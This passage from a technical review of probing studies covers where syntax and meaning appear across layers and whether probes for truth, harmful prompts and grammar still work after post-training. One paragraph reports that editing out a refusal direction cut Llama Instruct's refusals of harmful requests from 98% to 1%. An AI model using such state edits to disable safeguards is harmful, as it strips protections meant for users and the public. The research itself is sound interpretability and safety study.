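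Adding adverbs varied the distance between subject and verb. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", three words separate the subject from its verb, but the two are still one link apart in the tree. A distance of about three words was enough to lower accuracy on this link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the probes are biased towards linking words that are close together. The probes also made mistakes when another noun stood next to the verb, as "cat" does in "The mouse by the cat moves". These errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, so the probes apparently get some help from subject-verb agreement when the nouns differ.

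The test sentences varied depth by nesting clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are always neighbours, so only their depth in the tree changes. Probe accuracy fell as depth increased. In ordinary text, the probes did no better on links ten levels down than a baseline that used distances between the raw states, with no trained map. Word predictability made little difference. Overall, the probes still recovered links far better than the baselines.

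Diego-Simón and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, halfway up the two decoders and two thirds of the way up BERT-large, so they don't provide a layer profile. Their results still affect how we should read other studies' profiles, because linking each word to its neighbour recovers almost half of the links in ordinary English text. A total score therefore mostly reflects short links. Long links may peak later, since long-distance agreement in BERT needed deeper layers. A layer profile for long links in a modern decoder would be a better test of where syntax is worked out than another total score.

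It's also unclear how purely syntactic the structural probe is. Kennedy compared 33,120 sentences such as "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". The two have the same dependency tree, but in generative grammar "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed". A probe trained only on dependency trees placed "they" and "annoy" further apart with verbs like "wanted" (2.04 on average) than with verbs like "seemed" (1.82). The distance between "annoy" and "him", which shouldn't depend on the first verb, was 1.50 in both cases. The difference in distance between the subject and the embedded verb was significant in seven of the eight models, including both Qwen models, and marginal in GPT-2 medium.

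Kennedy interprets this as evidence that the models represent more syntax than a dependency tree contains. But the sentences also differ in meaning, because the subject of "wanted" is the one who wants something, while the subject of "seemed" has no such role. Kennedy accepts that this extra role might explain the result, and argues that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated anyway. If so, a curve labelled "syntax" may include some semantic information, and it is less meaningful to ask which of the two peaks first.

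### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) measured syntax and meaning at every layer of the same model. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, far larger than the models in most probing studies. They repeated the experiments on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

They paired about 2,000 English sentences with syntactic twins and paraphrases. A twin has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, as with "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". A paraphrase has the same meaning in different words and usually a different structure, as with "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

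Their main measure needs no trained probe. It tests whether sentences that are close together in one set have counterparts that are close together in the other. Suppose that, among the original sentences, number 12 is nearest to number 80. If the states mainly reflect syntax, twin 12 should also be near twin 80. With $N$ pairs of sentences, the similarity of sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

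where $r^A_{ij}=1$ means that the two sentences are nearest neighbours in $A$, and $r^B_{ij}$ is the rank of the same pair by distance in $B$. Each sum has $N$ terms. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$, so the sums add up to about $N^2$ and the similarity is 0. If every nearest neighbour matches, all the ranks are 1, the sums add up to only $2N$, and the similarity with 2,000 pairs is 0.999.

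In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between syntactic twins was above 0.7 at every layer when each sentence's vector was the concatenated states of its last six tokens. When the states were averaged instead, which discards word order, the similarity was lower but still above 0.4 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases started low, was high in the middle layers, and clearly fell only at the last layer. Results for Qwen2 and Gemma 3 were broadly the same, except that in Gemma 3 the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

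In DeepSeek-V3, then, syntax is present from the first layers and meaning appears in the middle ones. Meaning still comes later than syntax, but syntax doesn't peak and then decline as meaning appears. Syntax is also more evenly spread across the layers than meaning, whereas in Niu and colleagues' alternative account of BERT, semantic information is the most evenly spread.

The design of the experiment accounts for part of this result. Twins share a sequence of parts of speech, and a model can get most parts of speech from the words alone. Paraphrases use different words and structures, so their early states are bound to differ. We would therefore expect syntax to appear first even in a model that computes syntax and meaning at the same depth. Sentences with the same parts of speech can also have different syntactic structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the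 eating, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples and found that their sequences mostly correspond to one structure each. The sentences are therefore well matched, but this doesn't show at which layer the model works out the structure. Syntax's continued prominence in the upper layers and the peak in meaning at the centre are more informative findings, because the design doesn't guarantee them.

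### Removing one and keeping the other

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to separate syntax from meaning inside the states. They averaged the states of many sentences with the same parts of speech, so that the differences in meaning would roughly cancel out and leave a vector for the shared syntax. For meaning, they averaged the states of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed one of these averages, $c$, from a sentence's state $x$:

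$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{|c|^2}\, c$$

This deletes the part of $x$ that points along $c$. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $c = (2, 0)$, then $x \cdot c = 6$ and $|c|^2 = 4$, so the formula subtracts $1.5 \times (2, 0) = (3, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 4)$.

They tested the effect in two ways. A linear probe had to name a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and a search had to place the correct paraphrase among the three closest candidates. The table gives the best score at any layer:

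| Removed from the state | Parts of speech named | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A different syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A different meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the syntax average eliminates almost all the information about parts of speech but doesn't hurt the paraphrase search. Removing the meaning average hurts the search but leaves the part-of-speech information intact. This is good evidence that syntax and meaning lie at least partly along different directions in a very large decoder, which the layer profiles alone couldn't show.

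It is weaker evidence about how syntax and meaning depend on each other, because its two measures disagree about the effect of removing syntax. On the nearest-neighbour measure, removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the central layers, while removing meaning hardly affected syntactic twins. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on syntax, for instance on whether a noun comes before or after the verb. Yet in the table, removing syntax slightly improves the paraphrase search, from 0.85 to 0.90. This may be because sentences with the same structure but a different meaning are no longer close to the target, leaving fewer wrong candidates.

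The removal is also less precise in some layers than in others. With the token states placed end to end, removing the wrong syntax average had an unexpectedly strong effect in the middle layers, and Acevedo and colleagues do not explain why. Li and Subramani found that one or two directions account for nearly all the variation between states in the middle layers of some models. If DeepSeek-V3 has such directions, many of the averages may share them, and removing any average would then disturb every sentence.

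Finally, the two averages leave most of each state unexplained. The syntax part is larger than the meaning part in the first layers and smaller in the central ones, but even there they account for at most about 40% of the state's squared length. The sentences also had at most ten words. Longer sentences with several clauses would be a harder test of whether syntax and meaning stay separate.

### Where word meaning peaks in encoders and decoders

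Acevedo and colleagues tested only decoders, so they can't show whether where meaning appears in a model has changed since BERT. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared encoders with decoders, using linear probes to predict 58 word properties, which were either people's ratings or measures such as word frequency. The encoders were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa v3 large and two newer models for producing text vectors, BGE-M3 and Jina v3. The decoders were Mistral 24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B.

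Tikhomirova and Wulff located each property by its centre of gravity, a weighted average of layer depth, as Tenney and colleagues did for BERT, but they weighted each layer by how far the probe's score there exceeded its score at the worst layer. Frequency and other facts about usage came early, while concreteness (whether a word names something tangible), emotional tone and social meaning came later. With states averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it was above 0.70 for some pairs of encoders and some pairs of decoders. The orderings still agreed when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out frequency and the variety of contexts in which a word occurs.

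This is the best evidence for a shared order in newer decoders, but that order runs from how people use a word to what the word means, not from syntax to meaning as reported for BERT. None of the 58 properties is syntactic. Many are also closely related, since frequent words tend to be familiar and people tend to learn them young, so the properties provide fewer than 58 independent comparisons. A correlation just above 0.30 also allows large disagreements between individual models.

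The two types of model differ most in their upper layers. The table shows how often the best layer for a property fell in the top fifth of the network. If the best layers were spread evenly, about 20% would fall there.

| Score used to choose the best layer | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fit to the ratings | 29.7% | 0.5% |
| Selectivity | 7.4% | 0.9% |

Late peaks are much rarer in decoders on both scores. This is the clearest case of a peak moving earlier. In decoders, information about word meaning is often concentrated in the intermediate layers and declines more steeply towards the output. Qwen3 32B is a clear example. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the last layers serve the model's prediction task, which makes other information harder for a linear probe to read.

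Attention in one direction may not be the cause, because the models also differ in size, training data and post-training. The encoders have between 304 million and 570 million parameters, and the decoders have between 14 billion and 32 billion. Tikhomirova and Wulff say they can't separate these influences. They also found that models of the same type differ a lot, and that some decoders have profiles as broad as those of encoders. Comparing the matched encoder-decoder pairs in Ettin would be a fairer test.

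### How the choice of method moves the peak

In the table, the share of late peaks also depends on the score. For encoders, it falls from 30% with raw fit to 7% with selectivity, which is the raw fit minus the fit on shuffled ratings. A fit of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating, and a negative fit is worse than that. The fit on shuffled ratings ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it always raises the score.

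Subtracting a negative shuffled fit can reverse the ranking of two layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one layer has a raw fit of 0.50 and a shuffled fit of −0.05, while another has 0.48 and −0.20. The second layer has the higher selectivity, 0.68 against 0.55, even though its probe predicts the real ratings slightly less well, because its probe does worse on the shuffled ones. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, selectivity falls when a probe succeeds on the random labels, but here it rises when a probe does worse on the shuffled ratings, so a higher score may partly reflect more overfitting.

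Context also affected the peaks, which came later when the models received words alone. Adding context improved the scores for every property, with a median gain in selectivity of 0.11. Without context, the models' orderings were noisier, and encoders and decoders were harder to tell apart.

Despite these problems, two different methods support the advantage of intermediate layers for meaning in decoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff found it by probing words, and Acevedo and colleagues found it by comparing whole sentences. Acevedo and colleagues connect their result to two earlier papers from 2025, *Layer by Layer* and *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, which also found signs of deeper linguistic processing in the central layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff think the difference between encoders and decoders may explain an apparent conflict in the literature,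 because the studies that found a pipeline mostly used encoders, while those that found a peak for meaning in the middle layers mostly used decoders.

### Do the layers form stages?

If syntax and meaning are both strongest near the middle layers, a strict pipeline is less plausible. Graichen and colleagues favour a looser view, in which surface cues gradually give way to deeper structure and the phases overlap. This view fits the profiles from newer decoders better than one with separate modules, but it is harder to test because almost any smooth set of curves would be consistent with it.

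*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) distinguishes two possible uses of extra layers. A deeper model might combine features into more complex ones that a shallow model could not compute, or it might spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Only the first would create stages that build on one another, but a probe's score could rise slowly and peak in the middle layers in either case.

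The order in which a model learns syntax and meaning also doesn't show whether the trained model computes meaning from syntax. In checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, Acevedo and colleagues found that the syntax averages accounted for up to about half of the states' squared length very early in training, while the share for meaning grew later. A model could learn syntax first and still compute meaning directly from the words once trained.

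A proper test would remove syntax from the states at an early layer, let the model continue from the altered states, and check whether meaning still appears in the central layers. If those layers build meaning from the earlier syntax, paraphrases should no longer become similar there. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntax but measured the effect in the same states, without running the rest of the model on them, and they did not intervene during text generation. It is a reasonable hypothesis that modern decoders turn syntax into meaning layer by layer, but the evidence is mostly about where information can be read, with very little on how later layers use it.

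## Does post-training change what a probe can find?

Post-training changes a model's internal states, sometimes by a lot, but probes can mostly still read the information they look for. Researchers first studied this in BERT by fine-tuning it on a single task and probing it again. In 2020, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* reported that fine-tuning changed the upper layers most, and that its effect on probe accuracy varied widely with the model and the task. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) then studied instruction tuning in *Holmes*, a benchmark that ran linear probes for 208 datasets on 59 models.

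Holmes ranks models by win rate, how often a model beats the others. On average, instruction tuning raised the win rate by 10% for morphology (the forms of words), 5% for syntax and 4% for reasoning, and lowered it by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it, but the results are too uneven to be strong evidence for this. On morphology, Llama 2 Chat's win rate was 8% lower than its base model's at 7 billion parameters and 24% higher at 70 billion. A win rate can also exaggerate small differences. If ten models score between 90.0% and 90.9%, one more percentage point lifts the worst above all the others. Holmes also probes only the last layer. When Li and Subramani probed whole networks for word identity and inflection, assistants and their base models had nearly the same layer profiles.

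### Carrying a probe from one model to another

All of these studies trained a new probe on each model, so they can't show whether post-training has moved the information to a different direction. Probe transfer can:

1. Train a probe on the base model's states at one layer. Keep its weights and offset, and the means and standard deviations that standardise each coordinate.
2. Run the post-trained model on test texts and record its states at the same layer.
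3. Apply the old probe to these states without changing any of its numbers.
4. Train a new probe on the post-trained model, as a comparison.

If the old and new probes both do well, the property still lies along roughly the same direction. If only the new probe does well, the property is still decodable but lies along a different direction. If both do badly, a linear probe can no longer find the property at that layer.

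The method works because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models begin with the same coordinates. Moving a probe between separately trained models first requires a translation between their states. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) learned such translations from unlabelled text and found that better alignment between two models' states did not mean better probe transfer.

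### Truth

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, transferred probes that tell true statements from false ones. Their probe needs almost no training. It subtracts the average state of false statements from the average state of true ones,

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

and uses the result as its weights. They read the states at the last token of each statement, at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 of Mistral 7B. Each probe learned from five sets of statements and faced a sixth on a different topic. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where "new" is a probe from the Instruct model itself and "old" is the base model's probe.

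| Test statements | Llama base | Llama Instruct, new | Llama Instruct, old | Mistral Instruct, new | Mistral Instruct, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities ("Kozhikode is in India") | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words ("piel" means "skin") | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
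| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The old probe does better than the new one in seven of the twelve comparisons, and the differences run from −2.3 to +4.7 points. The old probe can do better because both probes have to generalise to an unfamiliar topic, and either may happen to do it better. In the first row, the base probe gets 81% of the city statements right on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model, so post-training seems to have pushed true and false statements further apart along a direction that already existed.

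Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning, and the old probe was within about 2 points of the new one on every topic. They dropped a fine-tuned Mistral because it performed at chance on these statements. That is reasonable, but the results therefore leave out the one model whose post-training might have damaged the information.

Refusal directions, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to Llama Instruct. Du and colleagues subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then edited the models' states with the resulting direction. Removing Llama Instruct's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Adding the Instruct model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction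 made it refuse 8%. The base direction had a larger effect on the version with only supervised fine-tuning, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

This experiment measures how a model behaves after an edit, not what a probe can read. The input format also differed, because the post-trained models received their official chat templates and the base models templates that Du and colleagues had made up. So the result doesn't show that a base model's probe would fail to recognise harmful requests in an assistant.

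### Harmful requests

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models with two successors each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. All models received plain text without a chat template, and the probe's input was the average state of the last eight tokens.

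The main test set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same alarming words in both classes, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested the probe on kinds of prompt that it hadn't seen in training. The measure is AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rotation is the angle between the base model's class direction and its successor's, where the class direction runs from the average safe state to the average unsafe one.

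| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: old / new probe | Rotation | Instruct: old / new probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

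The class direction turned by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The samples are small, and Tsatsos calls the accuracy similar rather than equal. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model, the data are compatible with an AUC loss of 0.045.

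AUC also depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so it stays the same if post-training raises every score by the same amount. That shift can still make a probe less accurate in use, when it needs a threshold. The threshold seems to have transferred less well than the ranking. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, compared with 38% to 68% for the same probes on the distilled models.

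It's also unclear how much of what the probes detect is harm. A classifier given only the text of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, only slightly below the 0.669 of the probe on base Llama. Some of what survives post-training may therefore be a response to alarming wording, and its survival would be less surprising.

### Why a rotated direction can still work

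Let $u$ be the base model's class direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the old probe reads along it. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the average safe state to the average unsafe state in the successor. If the angle between the two is $\theta$, the old probe sees a gap between the class averages of

$$u \cdot \delta = |\delta| \cos\theta$$

Suppose also that each class forms a round cloud, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The separation of the classes, which is the gap divided by the spread, is $|\delta|\cos\theta/\sigma$ for the old probe and $|\delta|/\sigma$ for a new probe aligned with $\delta$. The old probe therefore keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. For bell-shaped clouds, a separation $d$ gives an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the separation starts at 2, a 30° angle reduces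 it to 1.73 and lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89, so the angle can grow quite large before the AUC falls much.

The formula compares the old probe with a new one on the successor, so it doesn't predict that the old probe will do worse than it did on the base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spread is 1 in every direction and the class averages differ by (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 1.15) in the successor, a turn of 30°. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, so its separation is 2 in both models and its AUC doesn't change. A new probe would also use the second coordinate and reach a separation of 2.31, so the old probe would get 87% of the new probe's separation. Something like this probably happened in the real models, because in all eight successors a new probe scored higher than the base probe had on the base model.

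In the distilled models the old probe kept even more than $\cos\theta$. Tsatsos converted the AUCs back into separations and found that the old probe kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of what a new probe achieved, where the angles predicted 82% to 86%. The likeliest reason is that real clouds aren't round. If the second coordinate in the example has a spread of 3, it is too noisy to help much, and the best new probe reaches only

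$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{2}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1.15}{3}\right)^2} \approx 2.04$$

so the old one keeps 98%. Tsatsos's own explanation is that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. A duller possibility is that the new probes, with about 400 training prompts and at least 3,584 coordinates, fall short of the best separation, which would make the old ones look better by comparison.

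The evidence for the excess is weak. It consists of four averages (p = 0.035), and the excess doesn't appear in the instruction-tuned models. In those models, the old probe kept 88% to 99%, which was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two.

### Dictionaries of features

A probe tests one property at a time. A sparse autoencoder covers thousands at once and needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them,

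$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

with most of the $a_i$ equal to zero. If a dictionary learned from a base model also describes the chat model's states, the two models probably use many of the same directions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, replaced the states at a middle layer with the dictionary's version of them and measured how much worse the model predicted text. With $L$ as the normal prediction error, $L_{\text{dict}}$ as the error after the replacement and $L_0$ as the error when zeros replace the states, the score is

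$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_0 - L}$$

Replacing Mistral 7B Instruct's states with zeros raises its error from $L = 1.70$ to $L_0 = 10.37$. Using the base model's dictionary to reconstruct the states gives an error of 1.80 and a score of 98.85%, while the chat model's own dictionary gives 1.78 and 99.01%. The score is generous because almost any reconstruction does much better than zeros. A stricter measure is the share of the states' variance that each dictionary reproduces, which is 61% for the base dictionary and 69% for the chat dictionary. The base dictionary therefore misses some of the variance, but little that matters for predicting the next token.

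The method also worked on Qwen1.5 0.5B, except that the dictionaries failed on a few extremely large states (less than 1% of the total), such as those at the start-of-text token. The dictionaries failed altogether on the first Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues traced this failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the base and chat versions.

The information may still be there when a transfer fails. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries trained separately on the base and chat versions of that same Gemma model. After dropping about half of the feature pairs, it found a similarity of 0.84, against 0.008 for random pairings, on a measure that allows for a linear map between the two sets of features. A second measure, which compares distances between features, gave only 0.25. The chat version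 may therefore hold much of the same information as the base version, but in a rearranged form that requires a new probe.

Tsatsos summarises 2026 work on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which found that dictionaries trained on base models reconstruct the chat models' internal states 7% to 8% worse. The base model's features stay relevant in the chat model but become active in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift. This is a subtler problem for a probe than rotation, because the direction it reads is still there but responds to slightly different inputs.

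### Fine-tuning moves states further than reinforcement learning

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also looked at models post-trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their states had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, an angle of about 1°, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. In the distilled models, the cosine was between 0.79 and 0.96, or 38° to 16°. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

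The comparison doesn't separate the kind of training from the amount. *RL's Razor* (2025) comes closer because it compares models that reached similar accuracy on a new task through either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the task, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

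This similarity score is a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of texts is arranged in two models and ignores which directions the models use. Put the states of the texts in the rows of a matrix $H$. CKA uses only the products $HH^\top$ between pairs of texts (after centring), and a rotation $R$ of all the states leaves these unchanged:

$$(HR)(HR)^\top = HRR^\top H^\top = HH^\top$$

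A model whose states had all rotated by 90° would score a perfect 1, although an old probe might fail on it completely. The score of 0.56 is good evidence that fine-tuning rearranged the states. The score of 0.94 doesn't by itself show that old probes would work after reinforcement learning, and Tsatsos's cosines are better evidence that they would.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found many features that were almost unique to a fine-tuned model, and others that only the base model had, but few of either kind after reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed dictionary of features across 13 checkpoints and found that about ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of reasoning. Counts of new features may be too high, though. Minder and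 colleagues showed that the standard way of training a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by two models, can label features as unique to the chat model when both models have them.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured the distance between class averages for several concepts before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning shrank some of these distances, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserved them. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the base model fell in between, and a stronger penalty brought the distances closer to their original values. This suggests that how far the model drifts during training matters more than the training method. If so, a long enough run of reinforcement learning might move the states as much as distillation does. The distances alone don't determine what a probe would find, because a probe does just as well if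 the spread within each class shrinks by the same factor.

### Which layers change

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer* (not the 2025 paper with that title), fine-tuned one Llama 2 7B model on more than 60 language tasks and trained a separate model on each task. They used CKA to measure how similar the joint model's states were to those of the single-task models. In layers 1 to 9, the joint model was often less similar to the single-task models than the base model was, which they take as a sign of more general representations. In layers 10 to 15, it became very similar to all of them, and it stayed fairly similar up to layer 32. They conclude that instruction tuning makes states task-specific from about a third of the way up the model.

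The layers where post-training changes a model's states are a poor guide to where probes stop working. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that the largest shift in any feature rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, though some of that increase may only reflect larger states in later layers. Tsatsos found that the class direction had rotated at every layer of every successor, but the largest loss in AUC at any layer was 0.030, in the distilled Llama.

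Du and colleagues ran a model on a false statement, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a true statement, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards "true". The layers and positions where this worked were almost the same in base Llama 3.1 and its Instruct version, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. They also moved states between the two models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of these facts and added new ones.

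### Does any of this apply to grammar?

Truth and harm probes are imperfect proxies for grammar probes, but post-training should arguably affect grammar probes less. Developers train assistants to handle harmful requests differently, while few try to change how a model represents nouns, so a harm probe should be among the first to stop working. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it contains a capitalised word after the first, and how long it is. Distillation rotated these about as much as the harm direction, and rotated the length direction more. If directions in general rotate by about 30° and a harm probe still works after that, a grammar probe may well still work too.

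But the harm probe's task is easy, since it sorts prompts into two classes and reads an average over several tokens. A part-of-speech probe has to choose among dozens of tags at every word, and some of those choices are close. A structural probe depends on many directions at once. If each direction kept the same share $\cos\theta$, every squared distance between words would shrink to $\cos^2\theta$ of its original value (75% at 30°), and the predicted tree would stay the same because it depends only on relative distances. If some directions kept more than others, the predicted tree could change. An AUC on harmful prompts doesn't show which of these would happen.

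Few studies test grammar directly, and most of those train new probes, as Holmes did and as Li and Subramani did. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, probed Llama 3 8B for nouns, verbs and adjectives before and after further next-token prediction on abstracts, news and comments, which they call post-training. With ordinary text, accuracy hardly changed in the first layers and rose by 1.5 points at layer 32. This training did not teach the model to be an assistant, so small gains in the last layer, like those in Holmes, could come from further training of almost any kind.

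The more detailed work on syntax mostly uses base models. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 base decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 13, the probes placed "he" and "ate" closer together in "What did she think he ate?" than "him" and "eat" in "What did she see him eat?", although the two pairs are equally close in the dependency tree. None of these studies applies a base model's grammar probe unchanged to the assistant trained from it, so they don't show whether so fine a distinction survives post-training. Laubrock did apply probes trained on base models to assistants, but that work is mainly about how models use what they represent.

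In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on six base models to tell ordinary sentences from ones with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The probes then judged grammaticality better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. The researchers left out assistants because instruction tuning changes those probabilities in ways unrelated to grammar, which would make the comparison unfair. That is a good reason to drop the probabilities, but the probe doesn't use them and would run on an assistant without modification.

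## Does post-training change how a model uses what it represents?

Post-training can greatly change a model's answers about a text, for better or worse, while barely changing what a probe finds in the model's internal states for that text. Several experiments from 2026 directly compare the readout, the step that turns what a model represents into an answer, in base models and the assistants trained from them.

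### How a probe can succeed when the answer is wrong

Suppose a prompt contains a sentence, then a question about it, then "Answer:". In a decoder, the states at the sentence's tokens can't reflect a question that comes later. The model computes its answer from the state at the last token, so information about the sentence has to reach that position through attention. A probe on the sentence's tokens can find the information even if it never reaches the last token.

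A probe and an answer can also disagree at the last position. Apart from a final rescaling, the model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of the last state $h$, using fixed weights $u$ for that word. Its preference for "yes" over "no" is therefore

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

This has the same form as a linear probe, but a probe can learn whatever weights suit the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last state is (2, 1) for true sentences and (−2, 1) for false ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If the model's own weights are (0, 1), its preference for "yes" is 1 for both. If they are (−0.5, 1), the preference is 0 for true sentences and 2 for false ones, so the model favors "yes" only when the sentence is false.

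### Did a person write this text?

Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions, in German, whether a human or an AI had written each text. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each set contained both human originals and AI versions. The human chat messages had never been published, so the models can't have memorised them.

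The score for each text is the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well this score separates the two kinds of text:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

The AUC is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Say two AI texts score −1 and −2, and two human texts score −1.5 and −3. The AI text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and $d'$ is 0.95. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and a negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to get the higher AI scores. All four scores are below zero, so the model would answer "human" every time, but $d'$ is still positive because the AI texts mostly score higher than the human ones. Laubrock needed such a measure because in 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

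Linear probes at the last position, two thirds of the way up the network, reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well, so the information is mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models' answers made little use of it. These are their $d'$ values before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

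| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 | −0.10 |
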